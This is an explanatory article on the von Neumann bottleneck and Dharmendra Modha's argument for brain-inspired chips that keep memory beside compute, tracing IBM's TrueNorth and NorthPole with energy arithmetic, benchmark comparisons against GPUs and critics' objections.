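# Dharmendra Modha's argument against the von Neumann bottleneck

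## The von Neumann bottleneck and Modha's case against it

The von Neumann bottleneck is the limit that moving data between processor and memory places on a computer's speed and energy efficiency. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1945 described the design that most computers still follow. Dharmendra Modha, who led brain-inspired computing at IBM Research from 2004 to 2026, has argued that this design wastes time and energy when running neural networks, and that an efficient machine would intertwine memory and processing as the brain does. His group built three chips to pursue that idea: Golden Gate, TrueNorth and NorthPole.

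### From the EDVAC to Backus's lecture

Von Neumann wrote up the design while he was a consultant on the EDVAC, a computer that John Mauchly, J. Presper Eckert and others were planning at the University of Pennsylvania. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, released on 30 June 1945, described central arithmetic and control units, equipment for input and output, and one memory for both instructions and data. Such a machine repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, fetches the numbers that the instruction refers to, combines them, and writes the result back. An operator can change the program by changing the contents of the memory, without rewiring the machine. Mauchly and Eckert felt that von Neumann had summarized their work without crediting them, but the design came to be named after him. In a von Neumann architecture, a processor fetches instructions and data from a separate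 memory.

John Backus, the IBM researcher who created the programming language Fortran, coined the phrase "von Neumann bottleneck" in his 1977 Turing Award lecture, *Can Programming Be Liberated from the von Neumann Style?* He used it in two senses. The simpler one concerns hardware, and he explained it again for engineers in *Function-level computing* (Backus, 1982). The whole contents of the memory have to pass through one connection, one word (a small, fixed-size unit of data) at a time, even when the machine must do the same thing to thousands of words.

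Backus cared more about the effect on programmers. Ordinary languages follow the way the machine works, so a program becomes a long list of updates to single words of memory. To multiply two lists of numbers pairwise and add up the products, a conventional program sets a total to zero and then loops, changing the total once for each pair. In the style Backus proposed, the programmer combines three ready-made operations (pair the lists, multiply every pair, sum the results) without referring to individual words of memory. This is why Backus, in his lecture, called the connection between processor and memory an intellectual bottleneck.

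Backus also looked at machines that might suit the new style. One, designed by Gyula Mago of the University of North Carolina, was a tree of up to a million simple cells, each with its own processor and a very small store. In this design, Backus wrote, "storage and processing units are intimately linked". An IBM researcher had therefore published the remedy Modha favours more than twenty years before Modha's group existed, though Backus recommended it for speed and cheaper software, not for saving energy.

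The computer scientist John McCarthy replied to the lecture within months. In *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), he doubted that functional programming solves the bottleneck by itself. Parallelism solves it, he wrote, and programmers can express parallelism in sequential notation too. Hardware has largely followed McCarthy's route to reduce the time spent moving data. One stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory has 2,048 data pins, but moving many bits at once does not reduce the energy needed to move each bit.

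### What a memory access costs in energy

The energy needed to read data depends heavily on where the data sits. SRAM is the fast memory built into the processor chip. Memory on a separate chip is usually DRAM, which is dense and cheap. The figures most engineers quote go back to a 2014 keynote by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016), which Horowitz co-wrote, gave a similar table for 45-nanometre chips. A 16-bit multiplication took 0.62 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading 16 bits from a small SRAM took 8 to 11 picojoules, and reading them from DRAM took 640, about a thousand times as much energy as the multiplication.

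Those numbers are out of date, but reading from memory still takes far more energy than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a 16-bit arithmetic operation at about 0.15 picojoules and a DRAM read at about 5 picojoules per bit, or 80 for 16 bits, which is more than 500 times as much. Much of the improvement in DRAM came from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers beside the processor. Estimates for HBM differ by a factor of nearly two. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for the HBM3E type, while *LLMET* (2026) uses 5.7 to 6.6 for off-chip memory.

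A measurement on real hardware supports the higher end. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a test designed to draw a lot of power on three of Nvidia's H200 graphics processors (GPUs). The memory drew as much as 248 watts, about 35% of the GPU's power budget. At the H200's rated 4.8 terabytes per second, that is roughly 6.5 picojoules per bit.

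The gap in access energy between DRAM and SRAM, which matters most for Modha's case, has narrowed. Google engineers updated Horowitz's figures to the 7-nanometre generation. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, reports that the energy of a DRAM access improved by a factor of 6.3, and that of an SRAM access by only 1.3 to 2.4. Applying those factors to the 2016 table reduces the ratio of DRAM to SRAM read energy from 58–80 to 12–30. *LLMET* gives 0.495 picojoules per bit for a 40-megabyte SRAM, which puts the ratio at the bottom of that range. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a ratio of about 100, which looks too high for on-chip memories of that size.

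According to Pedram and colleagues, the energy of a memory access grows roughly with the square root of the memory's capacity, because addresses and data have to travel along wires across the whole array. The figures in *LLMET* fit this rule well. A one-gigabyte SRAM is about 25 times larger than the 40-megabyte one and uses between five and six times as much energy, 2.78 picojoules per bit. At that size, on-chip memory saves only a little more than half the energy of DRAM, and the large savings come from memory that is both small and close to the arithmetic.

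### What it costs in time, and how batching helps

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a conventional model uses all its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for each token. A model with 8 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes. That is far more than fits in the on-chip memory of Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, so the GPU has to read all the weights from its HBM again for every token. At the HBM's speed of 3.35 terabytes per second, reading them takes 2.4 milliseconds. A lone user waits at least that long between tokens, however fast the arithmetic units are.

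The energy is just as lopsided. At 5 picojoules per bit the reading costs 0.32 joules per token. The arithmetic, 8 billion multiplications and as many additions at 0.15 picojoules each, costs about 0.0024 joules, less than a hundredth as much. (This leaves out control circuits and movement within the chip, which would raise the processor's share.)

Faster memory helps, though arithmetic has improved more quickly. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. By Ma and Patterson's figures, eight stacks of the newest HBM could deliver about 16 terabytes per second, which would cut the example's wait to half a millisecond.

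The usual remedy is batching. A server with a batch size of 64 reads each weight once and applies it to 64 users' texts, so the same 2.4 milliseconds of reading yields 64 tokens instead of one. No user gets a token any sooner, but the energy for reading weights falls to 0.005 joules per token, only about twice that of the arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* compares data-centre chips against a line of about 300 arithmetic operations for each byte they can read. With 16-bit weights, each user adds one operation per byte, so by that measure arithmetic becomes the limit only at a batch size of about 300.

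Batching does nothing for the KV cache. To choose the next token, a model compares it with stored intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the same text. Those results depend on what that user wrote, so unless users share an opening passage the server must keep and read a separate cache for each of them, and every cache grows with its text. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about the size in the example, stores 65,536 numbers per token. If each takes 8 bits and every user has a text of 8,192 tokens, the sums come out like this:

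| | 1 user | 64 users |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read per step | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| KV cache read per step | 0.54 GB | 34 GB |
| Shortest time per step | 2.5 ms | 12.6 ms |
| Most tokens per second, all users together | about 390 | about 5,060 |
| Energy of DRAM reads per token | 0.34 J | 0.026 J |

With a single user, nearly all the memory traffic comes from the weights, as *HPIM* (2025) also observes. With 64 users, the caches account for four times as much traffic as the weights. Batching still cuts the memory energy per token by a factor of 13, but it makes each user wait five times longer. An operator can therefore avoid much of the bottleneck if it has many users who can wait, but not if it must answer a single user quickly.

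### Why designers do not simply use SRAM

On-chip SRAM can deliver tens of terabytes per second, compared with five to eight for HBM3E, a type of DRAM. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, which it accesses through a single transistor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell within a fixed period, for example 32 milliseconds. To read anything, it must first sense and amplify the faint charges of an entire row. A standard SRAM cell is a six-transistor circuit with a feedback loop that holds the bit without refreshing. It responds quickly but takes up far more area than a DRAM cell.

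Shrinking transistors has not closed the gap. McLellan reports that SRAM at 7 nanometres holds about a fifth as much per square millimetre as ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have allowed. SRAM also leaks current while idle, and *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that adding more of it to a chip significantly increases this leakage, though it shortens access times. NorthPole measures 25 by 31.8 millimetres, the largest chip its manufacturing process allows, and holds 224 megabytes. The 8-gigabyte model would need at least 36 of these chips for its weights alone, while one stack of the newest HBM can hold up to 64 gigabytes.

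Designers can bring memory and arithmetic closer together in two broad ways. In near-memory computing, they place arithmetic units next to blocks of ordinary memory, as in NorthPole. In-memory computing uses the memory cells themselves to do part of the calculation. These terms are not always used this way. Ma and Patterson call a design "in-memory" if the processor is on the same piece of silicon as its memory. By that definition NorthPole would be an in-memory design, even though its memory cells only store data.

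### Modha's argument

Modha studied at IIT Bombay and the University of California at San Diego, and joined IBM Research in 1997. Some of his early work there was on caching, which means choosing which data to keep in a small, fast memory. Caching reduces the effect of the bottleneck without removing it. On 16 July 2004 he founded the brain-inspired computing group that he led until he left IBM in July 2026. In his farewell post, *The Long Arc* (2026), he puts the group's funding since 2008 at more than $225 million and credits US defence bodies, including the research agency DARPA. In *About Me*, he also lists the Department of Energy and commercial customers as supporters. Since August 2026 he has run a startup that has not disclosed its product.

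The group's papers and talks make a case that comes down to four claims:

1. Moving data, more than arithmetic, accounts for the time and energy that neural networks use.
2. The separation of memory from processing is the cause.
3. The brain avoids the cost because it stores memory together with compute.
4. Efficient machine intelligence therefore needs the two intertwined.

How much data movement dominates is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the workload and on how programmers arrange the work. By the arithmetic above, data movement dominates overwhelmingly for one user's chat and much less for a large batch of short texts. Pedram and colleagues illustrate the effect of arrangement with the multiplication of two *n* by *n* matrices, the main operation of neural networks. A naive program reads one of the matrices from DRAM *n* times, which takes about *n*³ reads. If the program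 instead works through blocks of *b* by *b* numbers that fit on the chip, DRAM accesses fall to 2*n*³/*b* + 2*n*². For large matrices and blocks 100 numbers wide, this reduces DRAM accesses by a factor of nearly fifty on the same hardware.

In the talk *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time*, Akopyan (2024), who heads chip design in Modha's group, blames the bottleneck on the dominance of the EDVAC design, "which separates memory from compute". But separation takes a lot of energy and time only when a chip fetches data from far away and uses it just a few times. Modha's remedy is to shorten the distance, and the other is to use each fetched number more often. Jouppi (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that Google's AI chip, the TPU, reuses data more than 100 times in its grid of arithmetic units. If a chip with separate memory and heavy reuse can match one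 that intertwines memory and compute on the same model, at the same accuracy and response time, then separation itself does not cause the bottleneck.

The comparison with the brain is the hardest part of the argument to test, because nobody can build a brain with its memory moved elsewhere and compare the two. Akopyan says the brain is far more efficient than computers "in part because it stores memory with compute in every neuron", which allows for other causes, such as how seldom neurons send signals. A brain also serves only one user, so it can't share one memory access across a batch of requests as a data centre does. The analogy is a good reason to try a design, but evidence that the design works has to come from chips.

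If the first three claims hold, intertwining memory and processing is one way to save energy, perhaps the best one for a single user who wants fast responses. But the claims do not show that saving energy "needs" this approach. A design that reached the same efficiency with off-chip memory would refute that stronger conclusion.

Modha's argument concerns speed and energy use, not what machines can ultimately do. Given enough memory and time, a von Neumann computer can run any program that a machine with intertwined memory and processing can, though more slowly or with more energy. Modha describes his architecture as a foundation for "energy-efficient, scalable neuromorphic systems" and lists its advantages as lower energy use and less waiting time. His own words do not support the claim that conventional machines will never be intelligent. The closest he comes to a stronger claim is in a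 2014 report on an IBM colloquium, where he wrote of von Neumann computation meeting "fundamental limitations that are bringing Moore's law to an end". Moore's law concerns how many transistors fit on a chip, so even there he is describing a limit on hardware progress.

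## 2004 to 2018: brain simulations and the TrueNorth chip

### Simulating brains on supercomputers

Before Modha's group designed a chip, it simulated spiking neurons on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. A spiking neuron is a model neuron that sends a brief signal only when its accumulated input crosses a threshold. A timeline by Modha lists simulations at mouse and rat scale in 2007 and at cat scale in 2009. Scale here means the number of neurons and synapses (connections between neurons), not what the networks could do.

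Modha announced the cat-scale simulation at a supercomputing conference in November 2009, and it won a Gordon Bell Prize. It modelled about 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses on a machine with 147,456 processors that drew about 1.1 megawatts, and it ran hundreds of times slower than real time. The model filled the machine's 144 terabytes of memory, about 16 bytes per synapse, and the program had to go through all of it at least once per simulated second. The processor uses each synapse's stored state only briefly before writing it back, so it has little chance to reuse data. People who spent years on such programs therefore had good reason to see memory traffic as the main problem.

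In November 2012 the group simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, which it called human scale. The simulation used all 96 racks of Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 1.5 petabytes of memory, and ran 1,542 times slower than real time.

### The estimate of 12 nuclear reactors

In *Breaking News*, the blog post that introduced TrueNorth, Modha (2014) wrote that a hypothetical computer running this simulation in real time would need 12 gigawatts, while the brain uses 20 watts. In an October 2023 Nature report, reproduced on the forum SemiWiki, Davide Castelvecchi described the 12 gigawatts as the output of 12 nuclear reactors.

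The figure can be reconstructed by multiplying Sequoia's power draw, about 7.9 megawatts, by 1,542, which gives 12.2 gigawatts. The estimate therefore assumes that 1,542 Sequoias could share the work perfectly, with no overhead for communication between them. It also assumes 2012 hardware and software, so newer chips would lower the figure. Modha himself called the neuron models relatively simple, and more detailed ones would raise it.

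The 2012 run used Compass, a program the group had written to simulate TrueNorth, to run a network of 2.08 billion copies of TrueNorth's core. So the 12 gigawatts are the power a Blue Gene would need to simulate an enormous TrueNorth, which may differ from the power a conventional computer would need to do the same useful work as a brain. The group had also chosen its architecture before making the estimate, so the estimate illustrates Modha's case but can't have led him to it.

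The estimate also does not isolate the effect of the von Neumann bottleneck. Modha attributed the gap between computer and brain to both technology (silicon instead of living tissue) and architecture, and the estimate does not show how much each contributes. His group worked on architecture because it wanted a chip that existing factories could make.

### SyNAPSE and the 2011 prototypes

DARPA funded work on a chip through its SyNAPSE program (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics), which sought electronics organized like a mammal's brain. In November 2008 DARPA gave IBM and its university partners $4.9 million for the first phase, and later added $16.1 million for the next. According to EDACafe (2019), the team spent about two years on neuroscience, especially the macaque brain, and on simulations. In 2010 it began building two prototypes, San Francisco and Golden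 Gate.

Each prototype was a single core. Golden Gate had 262,144 programmable synapses, while San Francisco had 65,536 that could change as the chip ran, letting it learn. In Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember*, Modha called the design a critical shift away from von Neumann computers because it "integrates memory with processors". TrueNorth followed Golden Gate and could not learn on its own. The group had promised DARPA a chip with 1,024 cores, but in November 2011 it decided to build one with 4,096. Modha wrote that each core took up a fifteenth of the area of the 2011 version and used a hundredth of the power.

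### How TrueNorth works

Each TrueNorth core has 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a grid of 65,536 synapses where the lines cross the neurons. Each synapse is one bit, on or off. Every input line has one of four types, and every neuron stores a weight for each type, which sets the strength of its synapses with lines of that type.

According to lecture slides from the University of Utah, the core stores one 410-bit word for each neuron, containing its 256 synapse bits, four weights, threshold, current state and the address it sends spikes to. A core's 256 words take up about 13 kilobytes of SRAM, so the whole chip holds about 54 megabytes. The chip has no central memory and no DRAM.

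The cores work in steps called ticks, typically 1,000 per second:

1. Incoming spikes wait in the core until the tick in which they are due.
2. A controller takes the neurons one at a time. A single arithmetic circuit serves all 256, and it reads each neuron's word from the SRAM beside it.
3. The circuit updates the neuron's state *V* by adding the weights of the active inputs and a constant *L*, called the leak: *V*(*t*+1) = *V*(*t*) + Σ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *L*, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if input *i* carries a spike and 0 if not.
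4. If *V* reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets.
5. Routers pass the spike from core to core until it reaches one input line on one core. From there it can affect up to 256 neurons.

Like NorthPole, TrueNorth is a near-memory design. Weights never leave their core, and one short message can replace 256. Modha wrote that TrueNorth "has no clock", but it lacks only a fast clock for the whole chip. The routers work without a clock, while the arithmetic circuit uses ordinary clocked logic that runs only when the controller activates it. The slow tick keeps the cores synchronized.

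### Where the low power comes from

The group described the chip in Science in August 2014. According to IBM (2014), it had one million neurons, 256 million synapses and 5.4 billion transistors, was made on a 28-nanometre process and drew 70 milliwatts. IBM also claimed 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, where one operation is one spike passing through one synapse.

That is about 22 picojoules per operation. This figure covers the whole chip, including routing and leakage, but it isn't especially low. A 16-bit multiplication and a read from a small SRAM together took about half as much energy on older technology, according to 2016 figures from Pedram and colleagues. As expected from Modha's argument, TrueNorth saves energy by avoiding reads from DRAM, which use far more energy.

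TrueNorth also saves energy by running far below its peak rate. At 70 milliwatts and 46 billion operations per second per watt, it performs about 3.2 billion operations per second. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, in an August 2014 Facebook post excerpted on the blog bookmarks2022, put its peak at 266 billion. The 70-milliwatt figure therefore describes a chip working at about 1% of its capacity. Real neurons are mostly inactive too, so this is a fair imitation of the brain, but the energy it saves is separate from the energy saved by keeping memory close to the processor.

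The review *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* instead credits TrueNorth's low power to its advanced 28-nanometre process. That can't be the main reason, since Nvidia's 2014 GPUs also used a 28-nanometre process and drew hundreds of watts. Modha did thank Samsung, which made the chip, for a low-power process that matched the low-power architecture.

In 2014, Modha argued more broadly that computers had developed in a direction "diametrically opposite to the computing paradigm of the brain". He repeated this in nearly the same words in his essay *TrueNorth's neurons to revolutionize system architecture*, and that November he joined a conference panel called "Beyond Von Neumann". But he also wrote that his group had not built "the brain, or any brain", and he compared TrueNorth to the right half of the brain, good at slow pattern recognition, and conventional computers to the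 calculating left half. He was therefore arguing for a second kind of computer to work alongside conventional ones rather than replace them.

In the post, Modha also set a target of a rack of 4,096 chips with a trillion synapses, drawing about 4 kilowatts. The 2012 network would fill about 124 such racks and need roughly 500 kilowatts, which is 24,000 times less than the Blue Gene estimate but 25,000 times more than the brain. The chips, at 70 milliwatts each, would use only about 7% of the 500 kilowatts, and the rest of the system would use the remainder.

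### LeCun's objection

TrueNorth's low power use would matter little if the chip gave worse answers, and LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, became its best-known critic on this point. At a talk described in the 2015 post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry*, he said that spiking approaches like IBM's had not beaten any existing benchmark. The post counters that LeCun's own method had also gone two decades without beating one, which is a reason to keep funding the research but not to buy the chip.

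LeCun had himself built hardware for his method, the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) describes ANNA, a Bell Labs chip of the early 1990s that ran such networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations, with comparable accuracy at reading handwritten digits. The Next Platform's *A Glimpse into the Future of Deep Learning Hardware* explains that ANNA's design limited traffic with external memory. The chip held its weights as charges on capacitors, which it refreshed from an external memory, and used shift registers to apply them across the image. LeCun's group had addressed the bottleneck twenty years before TrueNorth, largely by reusing data.

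His later NeuFlow project, built on a reprogrammable chip in 2010, passed results from one operation to the next without writing them to external memory. It performed about 150 billion operations per second on 10 watts, or 15 billion per watt. TrueNorth performs only about three times as many per watt, and its operations are simpler because a spike is a single bit. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a more conventional specialized chip could achieve much of TrueNorth's advantage over ordinary processors.

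In 2019 LeCun still held that no learning method for spiking neurons had come close to the accuracy of conventional training. But like Modha, he wanted hardware that works well at a batch size of one, and thought chips that use energy only for active neurons might eventually solve the power problem.

### Running convolutional networks on TrueNorth

In September 2016, Esser, Merolla and colleagues at IBM published *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* in PNAS. They trained convolutional networks on ordinary GPUs, but under TrueNorth's restrictions from the start. Every weight had to be −1, 0 or 1, and every neuron's output had to be 0 or 1. Because the output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, gradient descent, the usual training method, has no slope to follow. Esser and colleagues substituted an artificial slope near the threshold. They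 also kept a precise copy of each weight, which training adjusted in small steps, and rounded it to one of the three allowed values whenever the network ran.

They tested the networks on eight sets of images and sounds:

| Task | Best conventional network or method | TrueNorth, one chip | TrueNorth, largest network | Images or sounds per second, one chip | Power, one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
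| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 91.7% | 83.4% | 89.3% | 1,249 | 204 mW |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 65.4% | 55.6% | 65.5% | 1,526 | 208 mW |
| House numbers | 98.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 2,526 | 257 mW |
| Traffic signs | 99.5% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 1,615 | 201 mW |
| Company logos | 93.7% | 85.7% | 90.4% | 1,775 | 172 mW |
| Detecting speech in noise | 95.0% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 1,539 | 26 mW |
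| Speech sounds, boundaries given | 83.3% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 2,610 | 143 mW |
| Speech sounds, no boundaries | 72.1% | 71.2% | 73.5% | 2,107 | 166 mW |

The largest networks came within about three points of the best conventional result on every task and beat it on three of them. This refutes the strongest form of the objection, that a chip built for spiking neurons can't run modern networks well.

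The results do not show high accuracy and low power together. The abstract reports near-state-of-the-art accuracy and a power draw of 25 to 275 milliwatts, but the power figures are for the one-chip networks. Three of those were eight to ten percentage points less accurate than the state of the art, and the one for CIFAR-10 made twice as many errors as the best conventional network. The largest networks, apart from the one for detecting speech, needed between three and eight chips, and Esser and colleagues ran them only in simulation. If power grows with the number of cores, the larger CIFAR-10 network would use about 1.6 watts. It would process fewer than 800 images per joule, compared with about 6,100 for the one-chip version, and would still be less accurate than the best conventional network.

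The power figures also leave out sensors, communication with the chip and the step that turns an image into spikes. Esser and colleagues also did not measure a GPU or any other chip at equal accuracy, which would have shown whether TrueNorth used less energy for the same result. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made this complaint in 2017 in IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, saying that any energy advantage disappears once accuracy is taken into account. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and neither the article nor the IBM paper gives measurements that could test his claim.

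The group also did not test on ImageNet, the much larger image collection that had made convolutional networks well known. Hunsberger and Eliasmith (2016) trained spiking networks on it in *Training Spiking Deep Networks for Neuromorphic Hardware*, but claimed the best results only among networks of the same spiking type.

### What TrueNorth lacked

TrueNorth's most obvious limitation was the low precision of its weights. *Understanding the Design of IBM Neurosynaptic System and Its Tradeoffs*, by Cheng, Wen and colleagues, describes the usual workaround, which is to run several copies of a network so that the average of their crude weights approaches the intended value. Each additional copy takes more cores. Even the three-valued weights used by Esser and colleagues needed two input lines each, which cut the inputs available to a neuron from 256 to 128.

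Fixing the weights in place also meant storing many copies of them. A conventional chip can fetch a filter once and apply it across a whole image. On TrueNorth, each core handles only a few positions, four in a typical layer, so an image of 32 by 32 positions needs the same filter in 256 cores. Intertwining memory with processing removed the traffic between them but filled scarce on-chip memory with duplicates, in the kind of network where reusing weights works best.

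The spikes mattered less than the name "spiking neuron" suggests. Esser and colleagues reset each neuron to zero after every tick, so nothing carried over from one image to the next. This left a network of simple on-off units with very coarse weights. Its efficiency came from low-precision numbers and local memory, and it would have lost little if it had not imitated a neuron's behaviour over time.

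By late 2016 more than 130 people at over 40 universities and research centres were using TrueNorth, and the group later built a 64-chip system. But Brian Van Essen of Lawrence Livermore told IEEE Spectrum that choosing a suitable network and moving it to the chip remained a challenge. In its later NorthPole chip, the group kept memory next to processing but replaced spikes with ordinary arithmetic on 2-, 4- and 8-bit numbers. In 2025 Modha described the group's work as driven "not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture.

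## 2023 and 2024: NorthPole and its tests against GPUs

In *NorthPole*, Modha (2023) dates the idea for the chip to 30 May 2015, less than a year after TrueNorth's debut, and says his main motive was to cut the cost of the hardware. From 2018 the group turned down invitations to speak about its work. It presented the chip at the Hot Chips conference in August 2023 and published an article in Science that October.

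NorthPole runs ordinary neural networks rather than spiking ones, using low-precision weights and activations (the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next). It handles inference only, so developers first train their networks on GPUs. It has no off-chip memory for weights or activations. Only inputs and outputs move on or off the chip, according to *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025), which describes a later rack of 288 cards.

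NorthPole is fully digital and its memory is SRAM, but some surveys describe it incorrectly. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024) calls it analog and credits it with 35 million phase-change memory devices, which belong to a different IBM chip. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) lists it among spiking hardware.

### How NorthPole runs a layer

NorthPole stores each weight once, in one of its 256 cores, and sends it to the cores that need it, whereas TrueNorth needed copies of the same filter in hundreds of cores. Sharing weights this way effectively makes a core's memory up to 256 times larger, according to a passage from the Science article quoted in Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware*, a review by the chip engineer Fabrizio Ottati. NorthPole can hold networks 640 times larger than TrueNorth, with only four times as many transistors.

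Modha presents this as a deliberate departure from the brain. Biology ties each neuron permanently to its own weights, which suits a large number of slow neurons, while silicon works better with fewer, faster ones. NorthPole also departs from the strictest form of his own argument, because it moves weights for every layer it runs, although it moves them a few millimetres across one chip instead of fetching them from another.

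The group derives the design from ten principles it calls axioms. Akopyan labels four of them "brain-inspired": low-precision numbers, a grid of identical cores, memory near compute, and networks that connect the cores. The other six are specialization in inference, two more networks "optimized" for silicon, control that never stalls, training methods designed together with the chip, software designed the same way, and a very simple interface for the host computer.

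Each core has 0.75 MB of memory for weights, activations and program, which makes 192 MB in all. A separate frame buffer adds 32 MB. At six transistors per bit, this memory takes up about half of the chip's 22 billion transistors. Modha, Akopyan and colleagues (2023), in *IBM NorthPole Neural Inference Machine*, describe the parts that carry out a layer:

1. The host writes an image into the frame buffer, which queues inputs and outputs so that a slow connection does not hold up the cores.
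2. Before the layer starts, the instruction network delivers its program to the cores.
3. While the layer runs, the model network brings weights to a small buffer beside each core's multiplier. The multiplier performs 2,048 operations per clock cycle on 8-bit numbers, 4,096 on 4-bit numbers or 8,192 on 2-bit numbers.
4. Neighbouring cores exchange unfinished sums over the partial-sum network. Other circuits in each core complete the arithmetic at 16-bit precision.
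5. The activation network redistributes the results among the cores, ready for the next layer.

A compiler schedules each of these calculations and transfers in advance. An ordinary processor often has to wait for DRAM because the data it needs isn't in its on-chip cache. NorthPole has no cache, and its programs cannot branch according to the data, so eight threads in each core stay in step without waiting. The tradeoff is that the chip cannot be used for training or general-purpose computing.

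Modha and colleagues write that NorthPole has "no von Neumann bottleneck". The Next Platform writes that it is not a von Neumann architecture, which is harder to defend because each core keeps its program and data in one memory, as the EDVAC did. Unlike the EDVAC, NorthPole has 256 such memories, each very close to its own arithmetic units.

### The 2023 results on ResNet-50

In the Science article, the group reported results on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. NorthPole had 25 times the throughput per watt, five times the throughput per transistor and 22 times lower latency than Nvidia's V100, a GPU made on a comparable 12-nanometre process. According to The Next Platform, the V100 has 21.1 billion transistors and an area of 812 square millimetres, both close to NorthPole's.

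The V100 was a good match for NorthPole in size and process, but its matrix instructions work on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia added integer versions only in the next generation, Turing, which also used a 12-nanometre process. Some of the 25-fold advantage therefore probably comes from NorthPole's lower precision, and a Turing GPU would have made a closer comparison.

NorthPole's advantage in energy efficiency falls to a factor of five against Nvidia's much newer H100, which is made on a 4-nanometre process. NorthPole processed 42,460 images per second on 74 watts, or 571 per joule. The H100 processed almost twice as many, 81,292 per second, but used 700 watts, or 116 images per joule. NorthPole also processed almost twice as many images per second per transistor.

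The group took the numbers for rival chips from published sources instead of testing the chips side by side, and 700 watts is the H100's rated maximum. Other choices worked against NorthPole, since the group counted the power of its whole board and the transistors in its memory, whereas a GPU's transistor count leaves out its DRAM.

NorthPole also reaches its full speed by working in batches. In *Breakthrough edge AI inference performance using NorthPole in 3U VPX form factor*, Akopyan, Risk and colleagues (2024) ran ResNet-50 on a later, smaller board with a batch size of 32. They got 40,340 images per second on 65.9 watts, close to the *Science* result.

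Neural Loop attributes most of the GPUs' inefficiency to DRAM, but a rough calculation does not support this. ResNet-50 produces about 11 million activations per image. If a GPU wrote every activation to DRAM and read it back, at 8 bits each and 5 picojoules per bit, it would use about 0.9 millijoules per image. Batching makes the energy for reading weights negligible. The H100 used 8.6 millijoules per image, so removing off-chip memory could save only about a tenth of its energy on this task. Most of NorthPole's advantage must come from its specialization, its low-precision arithmetic and the short distances within the chip.

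### Limits that reviewers raised

Alongside the article, Science published a commentary by Iyer and Roychowdhury (2023), *AI computing reaches for the edge*. They considered NorthPole for "edge" computing, which means running a network near the source of its data, such as a camera. They called the chip a promising step towards low-power inference of this kind, but described its energy requirement as "moderate".

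Ottati was blunter in Neural Loop, writing that 74 watts was far too much for an embedded system and that servers were the natural place for the chip. He also suggested a fairer comparison than a general-purpose GPU: an inference-only test chip from Nvidia's researchers that had low throughput but very high efficiency.

IBM has since shown that NorthPole can run on less power. Akopyan and colleagues estimated that their board could process 11,115 images per second within 25 watts. That is about 445 images per joule, compared with 612 at full speed, so the chip loses some efficiency when it slows down. Akopyan's slides also show the chip detecting objects in video from two cameras on less than 5 watts, though this figure excludes the board around it.

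Memory capacity is a harder limit to overcome. McDowell (2023) noted in *Inside the IBM NorthPole Neural Accelerator* that NorthPole could not handle models as large as GPT-4. The Next Platform pointed out that IBM had not yet tried the chip on language models that generate text token by token. IBM ran that test the following year.

### The 2024 language-model test

In September 2024, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues published *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, which reports results for a server with 16 NorthPole cards. They took the design of IBM's Granite-8B-Code, which has 8 billion weights, and kept 14 of its 36 layers, leaving about 3 billion weights. They then quantized the model, storing nearly all weights and activations in 4 bits, and trained it further to recover its accuracy. On a set of Python problems with ten attempts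 each, it scored 29.2%, compared with 30.0% for the 16-bit original on a GPU. Both scores are low because the group cut the training short to concentrate on hardware.

Each layer occupied one card, except the output layer, which was spread over two. A token's data passed from card to card, while the weights and KV caches stayed in place. To keep all the cards busy, the group served 28 users in 14 pairs, with different pairs at different layers.

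The KV cache limited the number of users. Based on the dimensions that Appuswamy and colleagues give, one layer's weights take up about 109 MB, and the caches of 28 users with 2,048 tokens each take up another 59 MB. Together they fill 168 of the 192 MB in a chip's cores. With 8,192 tokens each, at most nine users would fit, too few to keep every card busy.

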